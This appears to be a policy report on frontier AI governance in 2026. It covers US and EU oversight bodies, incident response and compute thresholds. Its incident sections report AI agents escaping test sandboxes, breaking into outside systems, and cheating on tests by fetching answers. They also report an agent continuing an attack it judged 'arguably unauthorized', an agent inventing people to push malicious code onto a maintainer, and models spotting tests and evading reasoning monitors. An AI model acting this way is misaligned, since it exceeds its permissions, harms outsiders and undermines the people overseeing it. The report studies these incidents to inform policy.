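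CAISI has lost independence in 2026. In April, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the parent agency took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, questioned the White House about the decision in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

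By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month it was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. By November, staff were reporting informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). CAISI still had no permanent leader and still wasn't publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

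Closeness to the White House could give CAISI more influence than it had in June, when its tests had little effect. Some findings may also be too dangerous to publish, such as instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards. But outsiders can no longer check whether a decision followed the test results. If CAISI found a serious danger and the president's advisers wanted the model released anyway, the public might never learn of the danger.

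Congress could protect CAISI by writing it into law. The House Science Committee advanced a bill to do this in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise CAISI's funding to only $20 million, because House rules kept the Science Committee from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorized $100 million. Even with that sum, CAISI would have no power over companies unless Congress passed one of the stronger bills.

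### Plans for an AI emergency

Suppose a developer discovers that copies of its model are running on servers it doesn't own. Somebody has to find the copies, persuade or order the owners of those servers to shut them down, warn other possible victims, and decide whether the developer may keep running the original. A plan settles in advance who does each of these things and under what legal authority, so that officials don't spend the first hours finding out whom to call.

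The United States has parts of such a plan. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, ran two exercises with AI companies in 2024. In January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. The first exercise usefully simulated a security incident in a system that uses AI, but an AI agent that attacks outsiders on its own raises further questions, such as who can order its developer to switch it off. Sharing information under the playbook is voluntary, and CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. That November, CNAS was still urging the government to prepare contingency plans for AI risks and to involve AI companies in updating CISA's playbooks.

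An exercise helps only if someone fixes the problems it reveals. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran a simulation called Crimson Contagion, in which a new flu virus from China infected 110 million Americans. The draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge, and shortages of money and protective equipment. COVID-19 reached the country about three months later and exposed many of the same problems. An exercise on AI agents would probably reveal similar problems, and there could again be little time to fix them.

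The Pentagon has the closest thing to an official body for thinking about AGI. In the defense law for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study where advanced AI, including AGI, is heading and propose how the military should evaluate, adopt and control it. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

The committee has a mandate to look ahead, which few other government bodies have. But it deals with the military's use of AI and has no authority over what companies train or release. It also belongs to the Pentagon, which wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note. If the committee concluded the opposite, it would have to persuade the people who wrote that strategy.

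### Europe's three tests

In late 2025, Negele and colleagues judged Europe not adequately prepared for AGI and found serious weaknesses on all three of their tests.

**Strategic awareness.** Britain does well at following frontier AI, with at least 300 people in and around its science ministry working on AI policy and related analysis. The EU's AI Office has some distinguished researchers but can't match the pay at Britain's AI institute or hire as quickly. France has linked several existing bodies into an AI safety institute, which critics consider too scattered, and Germany has no such institute.

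**Competitive position and leverage.** Europe's best models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading models. Europe had about 5% of the world's AI computing power and attracted 6% of AI venture capital. Its strongest source of leverage is the Dutch company ASML, whose machines every maker of the most advanced chips needs.

The EU wants to mobilize €200 billion for AI, but only about €7 billion is new public money. Its five planned computing centers would have about 500,000 advanced chips combined, while OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025. Responsibility is spread across many departments and 27 governments, and every government must agree to decisions on taxes or the EU's budget.

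The first test matters most for guardrails, and Europe's result on it has probably improved since the AI Office gained its powers over companies in August 2026. The second test matters more than it seems to, because if European hospitals and offices depend on an American model, withdrawing it would hurt Europeans at once, and a regulator might hesitate to order that. Good European alternatives would make the threat of withdrawal more believable.

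Negele and colleagues recommend that the Commission's president order an "AGI Preparedness Report" within six months, led by someone with high political standing. Their model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy, which changed the debate in Brussels. They acknowledge that a year later the EU had fully carried out only 43 of Draghi's 383 recommendations. An AGI report could likewise describe Europe's unreadiness well but lead to little action.

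### Can governments improvise?

People who are less worried can point out that governments often look unprepared until a crisis and then move fast. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects something similar for CAISI, telling Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, until "some scary thing happens" and lawmakers suddenly want to strengthen it. On this view, small budgets before a crisis are not a major concern.

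The best example is probably the COVID-19 vaccine. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May, paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and authorized the first one on December 11. That was eleven months after the genome was published, far faster than almost any expert had thought possible, and the speed saved many lives.

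Officials improvised the program, but they could rely on existing law and science. Congress had created the power to authorize medicines for emergency use in 2004, protected emergency vaccine makers from most lawsuits in 2005, and in 2006 set up the agency that later signed many of the contracts. Government scientists and their partners had worked out how to stabilize the key protein of a related coronavirus several years earlier, and companies had been developing mRNA vaccines for other diseases for about a decade.

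Officials improvised less successfully where less had been prepared. The government's first COVID test was faulty, and other laboratories could not use their own tests without prior authorization until February 29. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December, but only about 2.8 million had received a first dose by then, largely because states had too little money and staff to give the injections.

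For AI, the United States has some of what made the vaccine possible: skilled testers at CAISI and the national laboratories, and companies that could be enlisted quickly. It lacks a clear emergency power like the one from 2004, and has only an export law that Commerce stretched in June. The SAFE AI Act's halting orders would provide such a power. The science is further behind, since nobody yet knows how to make an AGI-level system reliably safe, and government funding can't produce that knowledge quickly.

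The other difference is speed. A response that took eleven months was a great success against a virus that people could slow by staying at home. AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other outside systems before anyone stopped them, and an official who took even eleven days to find the right legal power might act too late.

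## Whether warning signs lead to action in time

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against outside systems or people during tests. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress proposed two bills. Four and a half months later, neither Congress nor the European Union had adopted a new binding rule in response. Some of the longest delays came before politicians were involved. Anthropic, for example, took at least six months to discover one of the break-ins by its agents.

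These months are the best recent evidence on r, the chance that a warning comes first and a working rule follows in time. Somebody has to notice the warning, and a government then has to act on it quickly enough. If the chance of the first is 80% and the chance of the second, once the warning is noticed, is 25%, then r is 20%, the figure used earlier for a government that waits. A faster legislature could raise r to at most 80%, because there would still be a 20% chance that nobody notices a warning in the first place.

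### What the agents did

During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed environment and went looking for the test's answers. They entered their first outside system on July 9 and the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on July 11. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they left each other messages and divided up the work. Some refused to take part, while another agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but that it still had a goal to reach.

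Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner gave the models internet access, though they had been told they had none. In the worst case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three cases.

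AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so none of them escaped. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 test runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several attempts came close to succeeding.

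The case of Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was milder. According to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), the security firm Frontier Security accidentally left a connection open during a test, and the model used it to look up the answers. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the model or the test setup was to blame. The incident is weak evidence of dangerous intent, since the model only cheated on a test and attacked nobody. But Moonshot has published K3's weights, so nobody could withdraw the model if it did something worse. NIST (2026), the parent agency of the US testing body CAISI, had already found that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself when told to.

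### From the first break-in to the first legal demand

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known act against outsiders | July 9 | January | July 25 |
| Tester discovers it | July 19 | July 24 for three cases, August for the January case | July 28 |
| First public disclosure | July 21 | July 30 | August 4 |
| First voluntary measure | July 19: begins stopping the test runs | July 23: stops all hacking tests | July 28: stops the test runs |
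| First official response | July 23: House bills and a White House statement | August 10: letter from House members | July 28: AISI is itself a government body |
| First legally enforceable step | EU information request, public on October 14 | EU information request, public on October 14 | None known |
| New binding rule | None by early December | None by early December | None by early December |

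Frontier Security's findings on Kimi K3 were public by August 7. The date of the test isn't public, and no government is known to have taken binding action in response.

OpenAI took 10 days to notice that its agents had entered outside systems, and disclosed its role 2 days later. AISI took about 3 days to notice, contained the problem within roughly an hour, and published its account a week later. Anthropic took at least 85 days to find the earliest of its first three cases, which dates from April. The company's first review missed a fourth case, from January, because the review did not include a batch of test records. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that Anthropic found this case in August while gathering material for an outside investigator.

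OpenAI had a warning in time to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but it never reached anyone who understood it and could stop the tests. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On July 5, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team had rebuilt the affected system by July 8, and testing resumed. The people leading that repair didn't know what the May discovery meant.

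The public learned of the incidents through a series of events that could easily have been interrupted. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16, before the company knew who was responsible. On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and its disclosure the next day prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In the cases Anthropic first disclosed, its models had entered three organizations. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything. If Hugging Face had also noticed nothing, Anthropic might not have searched its records that month.

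Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and did in hours what it says would usually take days.

### How four authorities responded

The intervals below start on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its role.

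| | First known public response | Furthest known step by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Two House bills, after 2 days | Senate investigation, after 51 days; no statute |
| White House | Statement that an adviser was monitoring the case, after 2 days | Voluntary accord with six companies, after 70 days |
| State attorneys general | Letter from 15 states, after 13 days | The same letter |
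| European Commission | Formal information requests, public after 85 days | Possible formal investigations, but none confirmed |

Congress quickly proposed two bills, partly because some of the legislation was nearly ready. The FRONTIER Act followed a longer draft from June. The AI Kill Switch Act would let federal officials order a dangerous model shut down. Senator Mark Warner had proposed government testing of powerful models before OpenAI's disclosure, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

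After that, members mostly tried to find out what had happened, and seven weeks after the disclosure they still depended on OpenAI for the facts. On August 3, two leaders of a House subcommittee, one from each party, announced a request for a briefing from OpenAI (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026)). Dozens of members wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic a week later. On September 2 their leader, Representative Greg Casar, called OpenAI's reply "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs they asked for (Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026)). Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the following week and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report (Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

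The White House took the incident as a reason for caution but did not commit to rules. "We're looking at controls," President Trump said on July 29, while insisting that the United States must stay ahead of China (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Reveals if He’s Looking at AI Controls*). Within days the administration showed companies its framework for reviewing new models. OpenAI's break-in happened before the model's release, but according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the framework had no process for publicly reporting such incidents.

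The September accord responded to the break-ins, but only with promises. After signing, Dario Amodei said that how to address the risks "is still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The administration can move faster. On June 12, before any of the break-ins became public, it took the strongest federal action of the year, using an export letter to force two Anthropic models offline because of what they might do. It isn't known to have sent OpenAI a similar letter after an actual attack. That may be reasonable, since OpenAI had already locked the research model away and had no foreign customers for it. Some senators disliked how the administration handled the Anthropic models, and argued in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) that even justified interventions can do broader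 harm if the process is "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable".

**The state attorneys general** made the most forceful demands. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop this kind of hacking test until it could run one safely. All 15 are Republicans, and a demand to preserve records is the standard first step before a lawsuit, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. The attorneys general would need a court to make OpenAI stop. A long pause would also remove one of the few ways to discover what a model can do before criminals have it.

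**The European Commission** was the only one of the four that already had a law written for such models. Its powers to enforce that law began on August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. Even so, its formal requests for information became public only in October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, Euronews reported. The existing law didn't make the Commission especially fast, but it gave its questions legal force. OpenAI could give Casar a partial answer and risk only bad publicity, whereas the Commission can fine a company that ignores it. (The US Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas, which also became public in October, are enforceable too.)

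### Did waiting work?

People who favor waiting can point out that events went roughly as they expected. AI systems failed on a small scale, somebody noticed, and everyone recovered. The companies then took expensive precautions that no law required. OpenAI paused part of its training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now expects staff to pause an activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic and AISI also tightened their testing. If legislators had passed a statute in late July, they would have had to rely on early accounts of the incident, because OpenAI didn't publish its full technical report until August 26.

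Supporters of early rules see the same months as a failure to act in time. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called the incident "a clear warning" about the absence of meaningful federal oversight. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", yet released Astra, a more capable model, on September 3, 44 days after disclosing the break-in. Axios describes Astra as the first model to reach OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. The government did not have even a voluntary agreement until the White House accord, 26 days after the release.

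Four and a half months is a short time for Congress, so the lack of a statute doesn't show that one will never come. But AI can change a lot in that time, and a rule that arrives after the next dangerous model is late however quickly lawmakers wrote it. The record supports advocates of waiting when they say that useful warnings can come before a catastrophe, but there is much less evidence that binding rules follow in time.

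How much this matters depends on whether voluntary measures count as action. They probably should for the flaws behind these incidents, because the companies knew where the flaws were, wanted to fix them, and did so faster than a legislature could have. But a company can drop a voluntary measure when it becomes too burdensome, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. And no new American law would have required a company to make these changes.

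### A drug and a worm

The United States has sometimes acted quickly on a warning. On November 26, 1961, the German maker of thalidomide, a sedative, began withdrawing it after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. The drug had never gone on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The Washington Post reported her refusal on July 15, 1962. President Kennedy signed a much stricter drug law on October 10, 87 days after the article and 318 days after the German withdrawal began. The law required manufacturers to prove that a new drug worked and get the government's approval before selling it.

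Congress could move that fast because Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill, though it had nearly died in committee. Kelsey could hold up thalidomide only because a 1938 law let the agency object to a new drug before it went on sale. Americans were also reacting to a catastrophe rather than a near miss, since thalidomide had injured thousands of children in other countries and newspapers printed their photographs.

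A relatively harmless warning had a much slower effect. On November 2, 1988, the graduate student Robert Morris released an experimental worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet far faster than he had intended. It disrupted an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected, but destroyed no data. The Pentagon's research agency set up an emergency response center within weeks, and a jury convicted Morris under an existing law in 1990. Congress didn't generally require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious hacks until March 2022, more than 33 years after the worm and ten months after a criminal hack led to the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline.

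The break-ins of 2026 look more like the worm. In both cases, an experiment got out of hand and alarmed specialists, few people outside the industry felt any effect, and voluntary fixes came quickly. The main resemblance to 1962 is that lawmakers have bills ready, so Congress might act within months if an AI system visibly hurt people. Two historical cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that preparation shortens the delay and that legislators may still wait for victims, which would be too late for a harm as large as the one L represents.

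### Would anyone see the next warning?

Developers are better at monitoring their models than they were in the spring. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on the tests that went wrong. When the company later ran the current version of the software on records of those tests, it found that the security team would have been alerted more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools.

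This works as long as the models write down what they are planning. In July the agents did so openly, and some debated whether they were breaking the rules. A system that concealed its reasoning would be harder to catch.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested. A model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, Mythos 5 attacked a real company partly because it mistook the company for a simulated one. In both situations, testers can misjudge a model if they don't know whether it is treating its surroundings as real or as a test.

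The number of reported incidents is also a poor guide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) asks whether the leading developers have all crossed the same threshold of ability, which would explain why so many cases emerged within a few weeks. Another explanation is that companies only started looking in July. Anthropic's January case supports this, because the break-in happened half a year before the cluster of reports. A drop in reports could therefore mean models have become safer, or that nobody has searched the records lately.

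Because the legal duties to report are so narrow, what the public learns about such incidents depends largely on who chooses to disclose them. If an agent broke into an American company without causing visible damage, the company might never notice, and the developer could decide not to announce the break-in.

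## What early rules cost, how they age and whether rivals gain

Economists have measured some of the costs of an earlier technology rule, the European Union's data protection law, but the laws on frontier AI are too new for such measurements. Existing estimates suggest that the paperwork would cost a large developer roughly 0.1% of what it spends on a model. Delay and the loss of a lead over China could have large effects, but these are still conjecture.

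It is easier to show that AI rules become outdated. The EU's strictest duties apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. By December 2024, a Chinese company had nearly matched one of OpenAI's leading models using less than a third of that amount.

### What a data protection law did to apps and news sites

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data, and it applies to almost anyone who handles data about people in the EU, including solo developers of small apps.

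*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47.2%.

The apps that were never launched probably matter more than the ones that disappeared, most of which had few users. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the law seems to have deterred future successes as well as failures. This suggests that developers couldn't reliably tell in advance which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate a long-run loss of 32% in consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay. That estimate comes from an economic model, whereas the rise in exits and the fall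 in new apps are counts.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, think much of the decline happened because Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps out of its store at the time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day in March 2018, eight weeks before the law took effect, while Apple's store had no comparable drop that year.

The critics are probably right about the apps that disappeared. In a survey of 650 German developers, only one in seven had removed an app because of the law, so it is unlikely that the law alone eliminated a third of apps, though the survey missed developers who had quit. The objection is weaker for new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that arrivals also fell by about half in Apple's store. Even so, the law affected developers worldwide and left almost no unaffected apps for comparison, so its effects would be hard to distinguish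 from a worldwide loss of interest in making apps.

News sites allow a better comparison. In *Does privacy regulation harm content providers?*, Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2026) compared European sites with American ones before and after the law. They subtracted the American change from the European one to estimate the law's effect, a method called difference-in-differences. European sites lost some page views per user, but they published as much new material as before and were no more likely to close.

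An earlier version of the study, based on 909 sites, suggests that the law may have harmed sites that depended on European visitors so little partly because they did little to comply. These sites either changed little or went back to tracking people after several months.

The measured benefits are also modest. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found limited change in how many contained tracking by outside companies. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviewed the literature and found that most studies report harm to companies, especially small ones, while the evidence on innovation was more mixed.

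### What compliance might cost an AI developer

The estimates for AI laws are forecasts, and people with a view on the laws made most of them.

| Rule | Estimated burden | Who estimated it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in a strict 2023 draft | 0.07% of the investment in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations; 1.34% at 10²⁴ | The Future Society, which favors stricter rules, from salaries and audit prices |
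| New York's RAISE Act, in an early draft | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Will Rinehart, a critic of the bill, by asking language models |
| A proposed federal reporting rule for AI developers | 333 hours in the first year | The US government |

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumes that five extra employees would spend at least three months testing each model. With an outside evaluation, documentation and a system of quality checks included, it estimates that compliance would cost about €0.8 million for the smaller model and €1.4 million for the larger one. The larger model requires 33 times the investment but less than twice the compliance spending, which is why compliance is such a small percentage of investment at the frontier.

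The percentages may understate the law's cost, because the investment includes the full price of chips that the company can reuse for later models. But even if the true cost at the frontier were ten times higher, it would still be below 1%.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, uses a shakier method. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, the American Enterprise Institute, which published Rinehart's article, had three language models estimate the first-year burden of the federal reporting rule, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Still, Rinehart's highest figure, 2,810 hours, isn't alarming. At $200 an hour, it comes to $562,000, or 0.11% of revenue for a company just large enough to face New York's heavier duties.

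New York's final law is milder than that draft and similar to California's SB 53, so the estimate is a rough guide to both. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state laws that passed mostly mirror what the industry already does. This suggests that they will have low costs but bring only modest gains in safety.

Rules for a few large developers avoid much of what made the data law expensive. If a million small app makers each had to spend €1,000, the total would be €1 billion, and many would quit instead of paying. If the developers of 20 frontier models spent €1.4 million on each, the total would be €28 million, and probably none would quit. New York also exempts companies that only use, host or build on somebody else's model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so the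 maker of an AI version of the flashlight app would owe nothing.

Early rules could still burden customers indirectly, because thousands of businesses build on the same few models. If a rule delays one of those models, every business that builds on it has to wait.

The large costs would come from delay. If a company expects a new model to bring in an extra $6 billion a year, each month of delay costs it about $500 million, hundreds of times the estimated cost of compliance. Patients and other users might lose more than the company does. The GDPR studies don't help much in estimating these losses, because the law didn't make companies wait for approval.

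The earlier comparison of policies assumed that an early rule costs $100 billion. Compliance costs for 20 frontier models would be a tiny fraction of that, so nearly all of it would have to come from delay, weaker competition or gains by rivals. Nobody has measured any of these for AI.

### How a model slips under the line

A law that covers only a few large developers needs a way to identify them. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. The number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) the model uses at once, multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below both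 thresholds.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes the practical advantages of this measure. Developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it from the hardware without seeing the model, and it singles out the companies with the most money. But it measures only how much computation went into a model, and developers keep learning to get the same capability from less.

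*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The Future Society estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, which puts it above the EU's threshold. Even at the low end, a threefold drop each year, the requirement would fall by a factor of 3^1.75, or about 6.8, in 21 months. A developer could then match GPT-4 with about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold.

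DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts V3's training computation at 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The close match with the estimate is partly luck, since V3 was better than the original GPT-4. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives V3 a score of 94.1 on a composite of four benchmarks, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's improved model of May 2024.

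Suppose the first AGI-level system takes 10²⁷ operations to build, ten times California's threshold. If the number needed falls threefold each year, a rival could match it with fewer than 10²⁶ operations after about 25 months. At the fastest rate, that would take less than 7 months. California's law would cover the first system but not the rival's, even though both could do the same damage.

Developers can also deliberately stay below the computation thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four methods that other researchers have identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. None of the thresholds counts computation used to answer questions. California partly addresses the first method because its count includes fine-tuning and later training, according to JD Supra's *California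 SB 53*.

Other kinds of threshold fail in other ways:

| Threshold | When a regulator can apply it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training starts | Efficient models, and models that gain ability by computing longer |
| Tested ability | Once there is a model to test | Abilities nobody tested for, or that the model hides |
| Company revenue | At any time | Well-funded laboratories with little to sell |

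A test of ability would have covered DeepSeek-V3, but a regulator can't use it to assess a training run that hasn't begun. A revenue test goes out of date slowly, but it exempts newcomers, which can be a weakness. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, at $32 billion before it had a product. It could train a frontier model without becoming a "large frontier developer" under California's law.

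For AGI-level systems, the amount of computation a project uses works better as an early warning than as a test of danger. Officials can use it to decide early which projects to watch, then use test results to decide which models need strict safeguards. A law that relies on computation alone will probably catch the first dangerous system but miss many later ones.

### Who can change the numbers

The EU has the most flexible arrangement on paper. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

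The Commission has been slow to use its power to change the threshold for "systemic" AI models. It planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025 (Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). In February 2026, an internal note listed the review among the year's priorities (LexisNexis (2026), *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold (Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

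The difficulty is partly that experts have good reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, so that the AI Office could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. France and Germany also wanted it higher, to ease the burden on their own companies. But catching every model with a given dangerous ability requires lowering the threshold as methods improve. No single threshold can serve both aims for long, so the Commission's power to designate individual models may matter more.

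Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology recommends updates every year (Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025)), but the legislature must pass a new law to change the threshold. New York gave rulemaking power to the new office that oversees its law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) treats this as an important difference between the two states. The office can adapt how the law works in practice, but an agency normally can't change a number set by statute.

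The data and AI laws don't age quite as critics of early rules expect. European lawmakers did amend the AI Act in 2026, two years before it will take full effect, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline records. But the part that went out of date fastest is a number that officials could have changed without new legislation.

### Would the lead pass to China?

Many opponents of strict rules argue that an American law would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. China might then build the first AGI-level system and gain the military and economic power that came with it. Despite its caution, the United States would still face the dangers of such a system, which a rival would control.

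An early study by Jia and colleagues, cited by Lefrere and colleagues, found that investment in emerging technology companies fell in the EU compared with the United States after the GDPR. But foreign companies that served Europeans had to obey the law too, and Johnson reports that they sometimes complied more fully than European ones. The AI Act also covers foreign companies that serve Europeans, and New York's law covers any large developer that offers its models in the state. Neither law would slow a Chinese company that kept its best model in China.

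How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. The best evidence compares leading closed models, which are mostly American, with the best open-weight models, which are Chinese:

- **General ability:** The research group Epoch AI put the average gap at four months between January and May 2026.
- **Hacking:** AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

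These figures may understate the American lead. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The leading American companies also have stronger models they haven't released. But Chinese companies keep some of their models closed too, so the best downloadable model isn't necessarily the best Chinese one.

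If a company is about four months ahead of its rivals, how much a rule cuts that lead depends greatly on the type of rule. Publishing a safety plan takes a few employees and needn't delay anything. A 30-day review before each release would cut the lead that customers see to about three months. The lead wouldn't shrink further with each new model, because the company could keep working on the next one during the review.

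Amodei's proposal to wait before using a new model to help build its successor is riskier, because the delays add up. If the wait added two months to each generation, American companies would lose six months over three generations, which is about their whole lead in hacking. A one-year halt would probably erase the lead.

This assumes that Chinese companies would keep the same pace if American ones slowed down. They might slow down too, because they catch up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American companies released weaker models, Chinese companies would have less to copy. No one knows how much this would slow them.

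### Chips and shared dangers

The United States can also slow China directly. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but for years afterward Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centers abroad.

Suppose losing the rented chips made a Chinese company take a year between major releases instead of six months. The extra six months per release would be three times as long as a two-month American wait. If chip controls worked that well, American lawmakers would have room for quite demanding rules.

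The record so far is less encouraging, since the gap in hacking narrowed on AISI's measure while chip controls were in force. It might have narrowed faster without them, but nobody can observe that. Scarce chips also give Chinese companies a reason to find the efficient methods that make computing thresholds outdated.

Supporters of early rules reply that Chinese leaders face many of the same dangers and have their own reasons to go slowly. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten the Communist Party as much as anyone else. China already makes companies register public chatbots, and its government has promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The registration rule shows that the government will slow its own companies when it sees a threat, although the rule is mainly aimed at forbidden content.

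Chinese companies have also made safety promises. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 alongside the large American developers. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and risky biology tasks that testers set it. Its successor, GLM-5.3, turned Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

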